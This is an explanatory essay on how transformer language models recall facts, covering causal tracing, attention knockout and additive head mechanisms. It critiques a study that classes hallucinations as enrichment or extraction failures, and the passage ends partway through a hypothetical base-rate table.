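# Inferring why language models misremember facts from studies of correct recall

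## How does a language model recall a fact correctly?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Predicting ordinary prose well requires a lot of information about the world, which the model learns in training. For example, given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, continues with "Seattle". The link between the tower and the city is somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a database. Some part of the computation retrieves that link when the prompt calls for it. Researchers call this factual recall.

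Researchers often explain a misremembered fact as a breakdown at one step of the process that produces right answers. Such an explanation requires a description of how correct recall works. Most of that description comes from three studies from 2022 and 2023, and later work has amended parts of it. The methods require full access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them with 20 billion parameters or fewer. We can only guess whether the description also applies to the largest systems of 2026.

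### The parts of a transformer

All the networks in these studies are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). A common word is usually one token, but a rare name can take several. For example, GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

The network turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. This vector is the first version of a running state that the network keeps at every position. The state then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds two contributions to it:

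$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of the attention sublayer, and $m$ is that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current state. The MLP sublayer applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately.

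In this design, information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. In the example prompt, the network therefore builds the state at the end of "Needle" without any influence from the words "is in downtown". Any information it adds there about the Space Needle cannot depend on which fact those later words call for.

After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If "Seattle" has the highest logit, it is the model's top answer.

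Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. The recall pathway is the sequence of internal steps that leads from the subject and relation to the object.

### Reading a state and replacing it

The simplest way to look inside the model is the logit lens, which *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) credits to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The running state is a sum of contributions, and the map from state to logits is close to linear. So one can stop a 48-layer model at, say, layer 20, apply the output map that normally follows the last layer, and list the tokens with the highest logits. Applying the same map to the output of a single attention head or MLP is called direct logit attribution.

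The lens gives a reading of an internal state but no evidence that the rest of the network uses what the reading shows. To test that, a researcher has to intervene. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measures how the output changes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the researcher stores the activations from a clean prompt, runs a corrupted version of the prompt, and puts one stored activation back. If the right answer returns, the component that produced that activation had a causal role.

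In knockout, or ablation, the researcher instead deletes a component's contribution during a normal run and sees what the model loses. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these techniques, groups patching and knockout together as causal methods. However, patching tests whether restoring a state is enough to bring the answer back, and knockout tests whether the model can do without it, so the two can give different results for the same component.

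### Causal tracing

The first of the three studies, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), used causal tracing. This is a systematic form of activation patching that needs three runs of the model on the same prompt.

In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenters record every state at every position and layer. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model now has only a garbled version of "The Space Needle" to work with, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the restored run they add the noise again, but at one chosen position and layer they force the state back to its clean value and let the rest of the computation continue. The indirect effect of that state is the probability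 it recovers for the object $o$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect, $P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$, is the full drop in the probability of $o$ that the noise caused, so we can judge the indirect effect against it.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The single state with the largest average indirect effect, 8.7 points, was at the last token of the subject in layer 15. Restoring this one vector, out of several hundred, recovered nearly half of the probability lost to the noise. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for the same site, which would imply a smaller effect of about 6.5 points, but the site stands out with either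 figure.) A second group of influential states was at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

After discovering the early site, the experimenters tested which sublayers were responsible for it. Restoring the MLP contributions at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The 6.6 points therefore came from restoring a band of layers around the 17th, which does not show that any one MLP holds the fact.

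A second experiment also supported the MLPs' role. Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer brought the answer back, while restoring one in higher layers still did. Freezing the attention sublayers did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle MLPs convert a representation of the subject into something that later layers can use to answer.

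From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs work as a kind of lookup table. The input encodes a subject, the output encodes remembered properties of it, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the proposal by rewriting the weights of one MLP to make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris, and the edits worked well enough to start a line of research on model editing. But Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that edits at other locations can change a fact too, so successful edits support the proposal less than they first seemed to.

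Some individual cases differed from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the first word was the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer, and for "Mitsubishi Electric", recalling the location of the headquarters did not depend on "Electric". In one low-confidence case, no band of MLPs within the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to use the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that the person played the piano. The overall maps were similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), with somewhat more attention at the subject's last token in the first layers.

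The ten-layer window can itself create peaks in a trace. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same window to LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and found two peaks at the subject. The later peak was an artefact of stacking the layers. In the early block, no single MLP had an effect above about 0.03, but MLPs 1 to 8 together reached 0.781, and adding the attention sublayer of layer 0 raised this to 0.943. Because LLaDA is a different kind of model, the result does not transfer directly to GPT-2, but it is a good reason to treat a peak in a windowed trace as evidence about a group of layers.

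### Attention knockout and the three steps

Causal tracing shows where restoring a state helps, but not how information gets from there to the answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies this in GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J.

Geva and colleagues' main tool is attention knockout, which relies on the fact that only attention moves information between positions. They set the attention score from one position to another at minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight on that connection exactly zero. This can, for example, stop information from moving from the subject's tokens to the final position at that layer. Because the information might still move at a nearby layer, they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

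Blocking the final position's access to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking its access to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. So in the example prompt, information from "is in downtown" reaches the final position before information about the Space Needle. Combining these results with experiments on what the states at these positions contain gave a pathway of three steps.

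The first step is subject enrichment, in which the early layers add attributes of the subject to the running state at the subject's last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, with common words removed. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The average of the subject's raw embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of this information came from processing inside the network. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%. The logit lens is an approximation that works poorly in early layers, which may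 exaggerate how steeply the share rises. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it cannot explain the whole trend.

In the next step, relation transfer, the final position takes in the relation that the prompt specifies. The states at the relation's tokens seem to be usable almost at once. Replacing them with their early-layer versions did little harm to the later steps, while doing the same to the subject's state did a lot.

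In the last step, answer extraction, attention in the upper layers moves the requested attribute from the subject's position to the final one. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to read the top token in each attention sublayer's update, and counted an extraction event whenever that token matched the model's prediction. In the Space Needle example, this would be an update whose top token is "Seattle". At least one such event occurred in 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries. The corresponding rate for MLP sublayers was 31.3%.

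At extraction events, the attribute ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's state, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000, and the attention update raised it to first. Enrichment has to come before extraction, because extraction fell by up to half when the upper layers were given early-layer versions of the subject's state. Attention itself also appears to hold some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the parameters of some head encoded the mapping from subject to attribute. Geva and colleagues thus shifted the emphasis of the 2022 account, which had put the facts in middle-layer MLPs. They found that early MLPs did the enrichment and attention did much of the rest.

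The three steps are the most common pattern in this sample. But about a third of the correct GPT-2 predictions showed no extraction event in attention, so this measure did not detect how the model produced them.

### Several contributions to one logit

In the three-step pathway, attention retrieves one attribute in response to a query from the final position. Chughtai and colleagues found that recall is more complicated than this. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used direct logit attribution to measure how much each attention head added to the logit of the right answer. They also split each head's contribution by source token to measure the contributions from the subject and the relation separately.

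The heads fell into three groups. Subject heads draw on the subject's tokens and raise the logits of facts about the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, a subject head noticeably raises the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt ends "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads draw on the relation's tokens and raise the logits of many answers of the right type, such as countries, largely regardless of which subject the prompt names. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads, raising the logits of a whole class of answers without raising the correct one more than the others.

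For the Space Needle, some heads would raise the logits of everything linked with the tower, and others would raise the logits of a range of cities. "Seattle" would get the highest total because it belongs to both groups. Chughtai and colleagues call this mechanism additive. Their criteria are that several components each raise the right answer's logit, that those components differ in what else they raise, and that the sum favours the right answer even where a single component does not.

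They illustrate this with a network that detects whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant term subtracts 1.5. The total is above zero only for multiples of 6, even though no part of the network tests for divisibility by 6.

The by-products of both kinds of head appear in the model's output. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. We would expect Albania from heads that promote countries, and Rome from heads that promote facts about the Colosseum. In recall of this kind, wrong answers also receive support, and the correct answer ranks first because its total is highest.

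The additive account keeps subject enrichment and describes the final step in more detail, so it does not refute the three steps. A whole attention sublayer can have "Italy" as its top token even if none of its heads singles Italy out, and the 2023 measure would count that as an extraction event. The additive account may also cover some of the correct predictions in which no sublayer had the answer as its top token, although nobody in these studies checked that. It rests on only 106 handwritten prompts over ten relations. Chughtai and colleagues examined a few other models only briefly, described the boundaries between their types of head as somewhat arbitrary, and did not try to measure how much each mechanism matters.

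### How well the map has held up

Researchers still start from these three accounts. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) give the same outline for what they call the canonical picture: subject information gathers at the subject's last token, attention carries relation information onwards, and attention retrieves the object. They list the additive mechanisms as a refinement.

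The largest change to this account came from testing other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the GPT models and most LLaMA models, the early MLPs at the subject's last token again mattered most. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention had a much larger effect than it had in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues concluded that these models rely more on attention than on MLPs to recall facts.

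Experiments by Choe and colleagues give conflicting results. When they held the most influential attention layers at their corrupted values, the indirect effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell by only 8.25%. Doing the same to the MLPs lowered it by 83.55%, which looks just like the pattern seen earlier in GPT models. They suspect that information bypasses a blocked attention layer, and they place more trust in a third experiment, in which they deleted the outputs of five consecutive layers and found that removing early attention did substantial damage in the Qwen models. Their explanation is plausible, but the answer depends on which intervention is used. They also checked whether the length of subject names, the size of the MLPs, the number of heads, the type of attention or the vocabulary explained the difference, and none did.

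A later comparison further weakens the claim about Qwen. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B and found the main early site in the MLPs of both, with early attention as a secondary contributor in Qwen. It seems safe to say that early attention contributes more to recall in Qwen than in the GPT models, but whether it contributes more than the MLPs is unsettled.

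Park and Jo also expressed the recovery as a share of the gap caused by the noise, which allows comparison between models. In LLaMA-3-8B, the peak recovery was 85.9% for the third of correctly recalled facts about which the model was most confident and 72.6% for the least confident third. The peak occurred at the same site in both groups.

Other recent work tests whether the MLP is the right unit for locating a fact. Some models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs and a router selects a few of them for every token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tried to trace facts to individual experts in two such models. In Qwen3, one expert in layer 44 had an effect that a comparable expert did not. In Mixtral, the effect came from the selected group of experts, and the single expert picked out for testing did no better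 than its control.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to the lookup table in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes. In the trained network, each subject's embedding already contained all its attributes, superimposed, and the MLP selected the one that the relation called for. When they gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the same frozen MLP worked for pairings it had never encountered, which a table of stored facts could not do. This shows only that the mechanism is possible in a very small network. Raw embeddings in GPT-2 and GPT-J have low attribute scores, which suggests that those models, at least, add much of the attribute information after the embedding.

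### Which facts the samples contain

The tracing and knockout studies detailed above that used pretrained models all began by choosing prompts the model could already answer.

| Study | Models | Facts | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (main results) | 1,000 | Generated text names the right object before any other capitalised word |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2, GPT-J | 1,209 and 1,199 | The model predicts the right attribute as the next token |
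| Chughtai and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-2.8b | 106 | The right attribute is among the ten highest logits |
| Choe and colleagues | 17 models | 100 | The model predicts the right object |
| Park and Jo | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Those that pass, out of 1,209 | The first token of the model's answer matches the full right answer |

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing only on facts that the model recalled correctly. They give this condition in the appendix, while the main text mentions only a sample of factual statements. They had GPT-2 XL continue prompts from CounterFact, their dataset of facts, and kept a text only if the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They cut each text off just before the object to make a new prompt, then drew 1,000 of these prompts at random. For the larger models, they reused the same prompts but dropped those for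 which the larger model would have given a different object.

The additive study used a looser condition. It would have allowed prompts where the right answer ranked tenth, although in most of the prompts it ranked first.

This selection made sense because studying how a model retrieves a fact requires cases in which it does retrieve it, and a restoration experiment needs a correct answer to restore. Causal tracing does produce wrong answers in the corrupted run, but the experimenters induced these errors by adding noise to the name of a subject that the model had just handled correctly. Natural errors, which a model makes on ordinary prompts without interference, could enter these samples only as near misses in the additive study, and even there the measurements concerned the logit of the right answer.

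## How did a map of correct recall become a diagnosis of errors?

The samples used to identify the recall pathway contained almost no natural errors. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied such errors directly in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They collected tens of thousands of wrong answers from three open models, examined the models' internals, and concluded that the errors occur either because the MLPs in the lower layers add too little knowledge about the subject or because the attention heads in the upper layers fail to select the right attribute.

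These causes correspond to two steps of the pathway, subject enrichment and answer extraction, as expected, since the study began with those steps. Yu and colleagues postulate that a model gives a false answer when either step is compromised, and they use experiments to find which components are "broken". With this setup, they can attribute an error to one step or the other, but they cannot show that both steps worked and something else produced the wrong answer.

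The postulate also leaves out relation transfer, the step that carries the requested relation to the final position. Yet Yu and colleagues observe that in many of the errors they attribute to extraction, the model seems to ignore the relation and names something closely linked with the subject, sometimes the subject itself. On the three-step map from 2023, these errors look at least as much like failures of relation transfer as failures of extraction.

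### Collecting the wrong answers

The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "The headquarter of Strait Shipping is located in". Yu and colleagues kept only relations for which each subject has one correct object, such as a product's manufacturer or a region's capital. This gave them about 80,000 prompts, but the twelve relations they list total only about 9,500 entries, so the larger figure presumably counts several wordings of each fact.

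The researchers gave the prompts to Llama-2 Chat (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They took the most probable token that began with a capital letter as the model's answer, and counted it as an error if the correct object did not start with that token. They discarded a prompt if none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised, which removed more than a third of the prompts for Llama-2 and more than half for GPT-J.

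| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Share of errors classed as enrichment failures | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Share of errors classed as extraction failures | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

These are natural errors, but the scoring method had some influence on the answers. If a model's top prediction was "the", the method replaced it with the highest-ranked capitalised token, whether or not the model would ever have written that token.

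In one of the paper's examples, the model completes "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April", and the right answer is "Ukraine". The model seems to have treated "formed in" as a request for a date, which is reasonable. In another, it completes "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", and the dataset's answer is "Germany". Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. Yu and colleagues use this example in their opening figure to illustrate a failure of extraction. One wrong label matters little among 25,000 errors, but they don't estimate how many others there are.

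### Sorting errors by the rank of the right answer

To decide which step had failed, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP at the subject's last token. Each reading ranks the whole vocabulary, and they noted the position of the true object $o$. They then took its best rank across all layers:

$$\rho^*_s(o) = \min_l \ \text{rank of } o \text{ in the reading of } m_s^{(l)}$$

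Here $m_s^{(l)}$ is the MLP output in layer $l$. They classed an error as an enrichment failure if the true object never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary, and otherwise as an extraction failure. The cut-off was rank 320 for Llama-2 and rank 502 for the other two models, which have larger vocabularies.

This line divides all errors into two classes, so the two shares in the table would add up to 100% even if most of the errors had nothing to do with either step. The extraction class is more doubtful because it includes whatever is left over. If "Germany" appears in the top 1% at any layer while the model processes "Nabokov", the correct answer "Russia" counts as an extraction failure.

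The rule also tracks only the true object. In the Korrespodent case, it shows that "Ukraine" stayed low in the MLP readings, but not where "April" came from. The model may have stored nothing about the subject and guessed from the wording of the prompt. Or it may have stored the fact in a form that the logit lens does not detect at this position, and another token then outscored it. The rule gives both causes the same label.

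Yu and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that for the vast majority of correct answers, the true object reaches the top 1% in at least one layer. In the rest, it never does, so a model can fail this test of enrichment and still get the fact right. This fits the extraction events in the 2023 study, where the right attribute's average rank in the subject's running state was also outside the top 1%.

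The test may also be too easy to pass, since the object has a new chance at every layer. If ranks were random and independent from one layer to the next, an arbitrary token would have about a 27% chance of reaching the top 1% in at least one of 32 layers. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many errors are in the wrong class. But it does show why the test needs a baseline, which Yu and colleagues don't report. One such baseline would be how often an incorrect country passes the test when the right answer is a country.

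A further doubt is that the logit lens may simply work less well on GPT-J's MLPs than on those of other models. Two thirds of GPT-J's errors fell into the enrichment class, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it lacks general world knowledge compared with more recent models. But GPT-J answered 26.6% of its prompts correctly and Pythia only 24.8%, while Pythia had less than half the share of enrichment failures. Both models learned from the same public dataset, the Pile. The comparison is complicated, however, because the filter left each model with a different set of prompts.

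Yu and colleagues then plotted the average readings layer by layer. In the enrichment class, the MLPs supported the true object much less than when the model answered correctly, while in the extraction class they supported it substantially. This difference mostly follows from the sorting rule, which used the same readings. Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly attention at the final position favoured the true object over 100 other tokens that the MLPs had promoted. Attention did this poorly in both classes. For enrichment errors, their explanation is that attention cannot extract what the MLPs have not retrieved. That is plausible, but we would expect weak support for the right answer near the output whenever a model gives a wrong one, whatever the cause.

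### A "truthful" run made with noise

The logit lens cannot show what caused an answer, so Yu and colleagues added a patching test. Causal tracing of correct answers starts from a clean run that gives the right answer, but this test had no such run. They therefore treated the ordinary, wrong run as the corrupted one and tried to create a truthful run to compare it with.

They measured the strength of an error as the log ratio of the probabilities of the wrong object $o'$ and the true object $o$, given the prompt $u$:

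$$y = \log \frac{p(o' \mid u)}{p(o \mid u)}$$

A positive value means that the model gives the wrong object a higher probability than the correct one. In the first run, they recorded $y$ and the output of every MLP and attention sublayer. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's embedding, kept the noise samples that lowered the ratio, and recorded the new value $y'$. In the third, they used the same noise but restored one sublayer's output to its value from the first run, which gave $y''$. The effect of that sublayer is $y'' - y'$, the amount by which restoring its output raises the ratio.

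Adding noise to the name "Korrespodent" can remove whatever in the name was supporting the wrong answer, but it cannot add the information that the subject comes from Ukraine. The ratio then falls even if the model has no more information about the right answer than before. A lower ratio is therefore weak evidence that the second run contains anything like successful recall.

The appendix supports this reading. About 71% of the noise samples lowered the ratio, on average from 11.7 to 2.3. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong object went from roughly 120,000 times as probable as the right one to about 10 times. So the model still preferred the wrong answer in the average "truthful" run. The main text gives a stricter condition, $y'$ below 1, and describes this as preferring the true object. But that preference would require a value below 0, and an average of 2.3 meets neither condition.

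The published paper also describes the patch in two opposite directions. In its list of three runs, a state from the wrong run is put into the noised run. In the explanation that follows, a state from the truthful run overwrites one in the wrong run and makes the model more factual. The first design tests whether a state is enough to bring the error back, and the second tests whether changing it is enough to weaken the error. Yu, Cao and colleagues probably ran the first, because it fits both the formula and their preprint, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), which calls the third run "mitigation-with-hallucination-state".

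The largest patching effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject's last token for enrichment errors, and from upper-layer attention at the final position for extraction errors. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues had sorted the errors by whether early or late components had the larger patching effect, so the two groups were bound to have different patching maps. In the published version they sorted the errors by the logit lens before patching. The difference between the maps is therefore better evidence, and it suggests that the two groups differ in how the wrong answer arises.

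This doesn't show that the highlighted components are broken. Adding noise to the subject disrupts everything the model derives from it, and restoring a state on the route from the subject to the output recovers some of that information. The studies of correct recall also found large effects in early MLPs and late attention. If a model strongly associates the subject with a wrong object, these components could be passing that association along normally.

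The enrichment result is particularly hard to interpret as a simple lack of knowledge. A gap in the model's knowledge might explain why "Ukraine" has little support, but restoring the early MLP outputs increased the preference for the wrong object over the right one, which suggests that those outputs also contribute to the wrong answer's lead.

Yu and colleagues attribute errors to slightly different components in the two versions of their study. In the preprint, they identified upper-layer MLPs as an important source of errors alongside attention, and presented this as an addition to the 2023 map. For the upper layers, the published diagnosis mentions only attention. The share of Llama-2's errors in the later class also rose from 68.1% to 77.9% after they adopted a new sorting rule and a new set of prompts. They don't report how often the two rules put the same error in the same class.

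### Do the two classes differ in other ways?

Yu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their categories are a "fabricated dichotomy". They reply that the two classes also differ on measures they did not use for sorting: how strongly the subject is associated with each object, how robust the wrong answer is to noise, and how uncertain the model is. This is a reasonable test, because we would not expect arbitrary classes to differ consistently on other measures.

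They measured association as the inner product of the input embeddings of the subject and an object. In the enrichment class, the average was 0.47 for the true object and 0.81 for the wrong one. In the extraction class, the averages were 1.17 and 1.69. Both associations were stronger in the extraction class, which fits the idea that the model has learned more about the subjects in that class.

But in both classes, the wrong object had the stronger association with the subject. Yu and colleagues emphasise this only for extraction errors, where they suggest that the model fails to offset its initial bias towards the wrong object. The wrong object's relative advantage was larger for enrichment errors, where its score was about 1.7 times the true object's, compared with 1.4 times for extraction errors. We would expect this pattern if a competing answer often wins, even without a failed step in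 either class. The measure is crude because input embeddings contain little of what a model knows about a subject, and the paper gives only averages over three models. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons that includes the wrong object's association with the subject.

The noise results differed more sharply. In the enrichment class, 86% of the noise samples failed to make the model rank the true object above the wrong one, compared with only 45% in the extraction class. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction error the model has already retrieved the right object and is "one step away" from choosing it, so a small disturbance is enough to correct the error.

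Another explanation is that the wrong answer in the extraction class may depend mainly on the subject, as "Russia" depends on "Nabokov". Noise on the subject would then remove that support and leave two plausible answers about equally likely, so the true one would come out ahead about half the time, close to the reported 55%. In the enrichment class, the wrong answer may depend more on the rest of the prompt, as "April" seems to depend on "formed in", so noise on the subject would leave most of its support intact. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data, but it accounts for both numbers without assuming that the model had retrieved the right answer.

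The published report has an error in its discussion of the last sign, uncertainty. Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment errors, and they connect this with earlier work linking ignorance to uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, so a higher value means less certainty. But their table gives 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors, the opposite of what they write.

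The sentence seems to be left over from the preprint, where it matched the values Yu and colleagues reported for Llama-2 (4.39 for the early class and 4.17 for the late class). The figures for the effect of noise also carried over unchanged, although the prompts and one of the models had changed. The published appendix attributes three enrichment errors to Llama-2, including "April" for Korrespodent, but the preprint attributes the same wrong answers to GPT-2 XL.

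These look like editing mistakes, and they don't refute the classification. But uncertainty can't count as evidence for it, because the direction of the difference changed between versions and the gap was small in both. An entropy of 4.5 is also quite high, equivalent to an even choice among more than 20 tokens if the logarithms are base 2, or about 90 if they are natural. Many of these errors were therefore probably weak guesses, and the results may not carry over to confident errors.

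### Fine-tuning as a repair

Yu and colleagues then used the diagnosis to design a repair. They fine-tuned each model on the right answers to questions it had answered incorrectly, with extra terms in the training objective for the two steps. The questions came from Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, and TruthfulQA, whose questions were written to elicit popular misconceptions.

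For a question $x$ with right answer $y$ and wrong answer $y'$ (here these symbols stand for answers, and no longer for log ratios), training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} - \lambda \left[ \sum_{l} \log p_m^{(l)}(y \mid x) + \sum_{l} \log \frac{p_a^{(l)}(y \mid x)}{p_a^{(l)}(y' \mid x)} \right]$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The probabilities $p_m$ and $p_a$ are logit-lens readings of the MLP and attention outputs in layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra terms. The first sum rewards MLPs for promoting the right answer, and the second rewards attention for promoting it over the wrong one.

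To test the result, they used GPT-4 to reword the training questions and measured how many the model now answered correctly. They also measured how many of the model's originally correct answers stayed correct. The table compares the method with plain fine-tuning and gives the second measure in brackets.

| Model | Natural Questions: plain | Natural Questions: repair | TruthfulQA: plain | TruthfulQA: repair |
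|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 41.8% (82.3%) | 47.6% (95.5%) | 44.1% (96.5%) | 48.2% (95.6%) |
| Pythia | 37.9% (89.9%) | 46.9% (92.4%) | 34.7% (96.7%) | 45.9% (93.5%) |
| GPT-J | 34.4% (86.0%) | 43.8% (89.4%) | 46.0% (92.3%) | 49.7% (95.8%) |

The repair beat plain fine-tuning on reworded questions in all six comparisons, by 3.7 to 11.2 percentage points. It also preserved more of the previously correct answers in four of the six. It looks useful as a training method, although the repaired models still got about half or more of the reworded questions wrong.

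These results are much weaker evidence for the diagnosis. Both extra terms directly reward the right answer, and the second also penalises the wrong one. We would expect such training to help whether the original cause was missing knowledge, failed extraction or a strong competing answer. The test questions are rewordings of the ones used in training, so a good score shows that the model learned the answers it was given, but not that its recall of other facts improved.

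The repair also targets later layers than the ones diagnosed as faulty. Yu and colleagues attribute enrichment failures to MLPs in the lower layers, but they applied both extra terms to layers 20 to 25, well into the upper half of Llama-2 and Pythia, which have 32 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. They chose these layers because their logit-lens readings showed the most information about the true answer there. This may be sensible for training, but strengthening the right answer in layer 22 is not the same as repairing an early failure to recognise the subject.

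A sharper test would have applied each term alone and measured which class of errors it fixed. If the diagnosis is right, the MLP term should mainly fix enrichment errors, and the attention term should mainly fix extraction errors. Yu and colleagues report results only for the combined objective, and they did not apply the sorting rule to the questions in these two benchmarks. When they explain why two rival methods did badly, they assume the diagnosis that the repair was supposed to support. They suggest that one did badly on TruthfulQA because errors there often come from confusing distractors, and that the other did badly on Natural Questions because the models lacked knowledge.

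### From a postulate to an accepted cause

Later authors mostly repeated the conclusion without the postulate behind it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes enrichment and extraction hallucinations as two failure modes that earlier research had identified. Its wording is almost the same as that of the abstract by Yu and colleagues. The paper then uses findings of this kind as empirical support for its own model, in which components inside a network compete to influence the answer.

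Cossio's 2025 survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists both classes among its underlying causes. According to the survey, gaps in the lower layers result in "knowledge enrichment hallucinations", and inaccurate extraction by attention in the higher layers can lead to "answer extraction hallucinations". The survey doesn't mention the 1% threshold or the small models behind the result, and it doesn't cite Yu and colleagues. It cites a paper about using several models to identify gaps in knowledge for the enrichment class, and a paper about knowledge overshadowing, which it lists elsewhere as a separate cause, for the extraction class. Neither reference would lead a reader to the experiments described above.

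The split between enrichment and extraction failures probably appeals to researchers partly because it resembles a distinction they already find natural. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports a poll of 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, who could select any number of dimensions they considered important for classifying errors. The most popular, chosen by 79.2%, was whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has. This distinction is broader, because a model could misapply what it knows when a wrong answer has more support, even if every step of the recall pathway works as it does when the answer is right.

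## When does success tell us the cause of failure?

Yu and colleagues started from the assumption that a false answer means a compromised step. This is a natural assumption for anyone who comes to errors from the study of correct recall. Written out, the reasoning behind it looks like this:

1. Correct recall requires component X.
2. Disabling X makes the model give wrong answers.
3. Therefore, when the model gives a wrong answer on an ordinary prompt, X has failed.

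The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. A car needs fuel, and draining the tank will stop it, but a car that won't start may have a full tank and a flat battery. The premises describe what would happen if X failed, while the conclusion is about what did happen. To reach that conclusion, we also need to know how often X fails on ordinary prompts, compared with everything else that can cause an error.

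### How often does the component fail?

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model answers 10,000 ordinary queries. X fails on 2% of them, and 90% of those failures cause an error. A strong competing answer (a wrong object that also has a lot of support inside the model) appears on 10% of the queries and causes an error half the time. For simplicity, assume the two problems never coincide and nothing else causes errors.

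| | Queries | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X fails | 200 | 180 | 20 |
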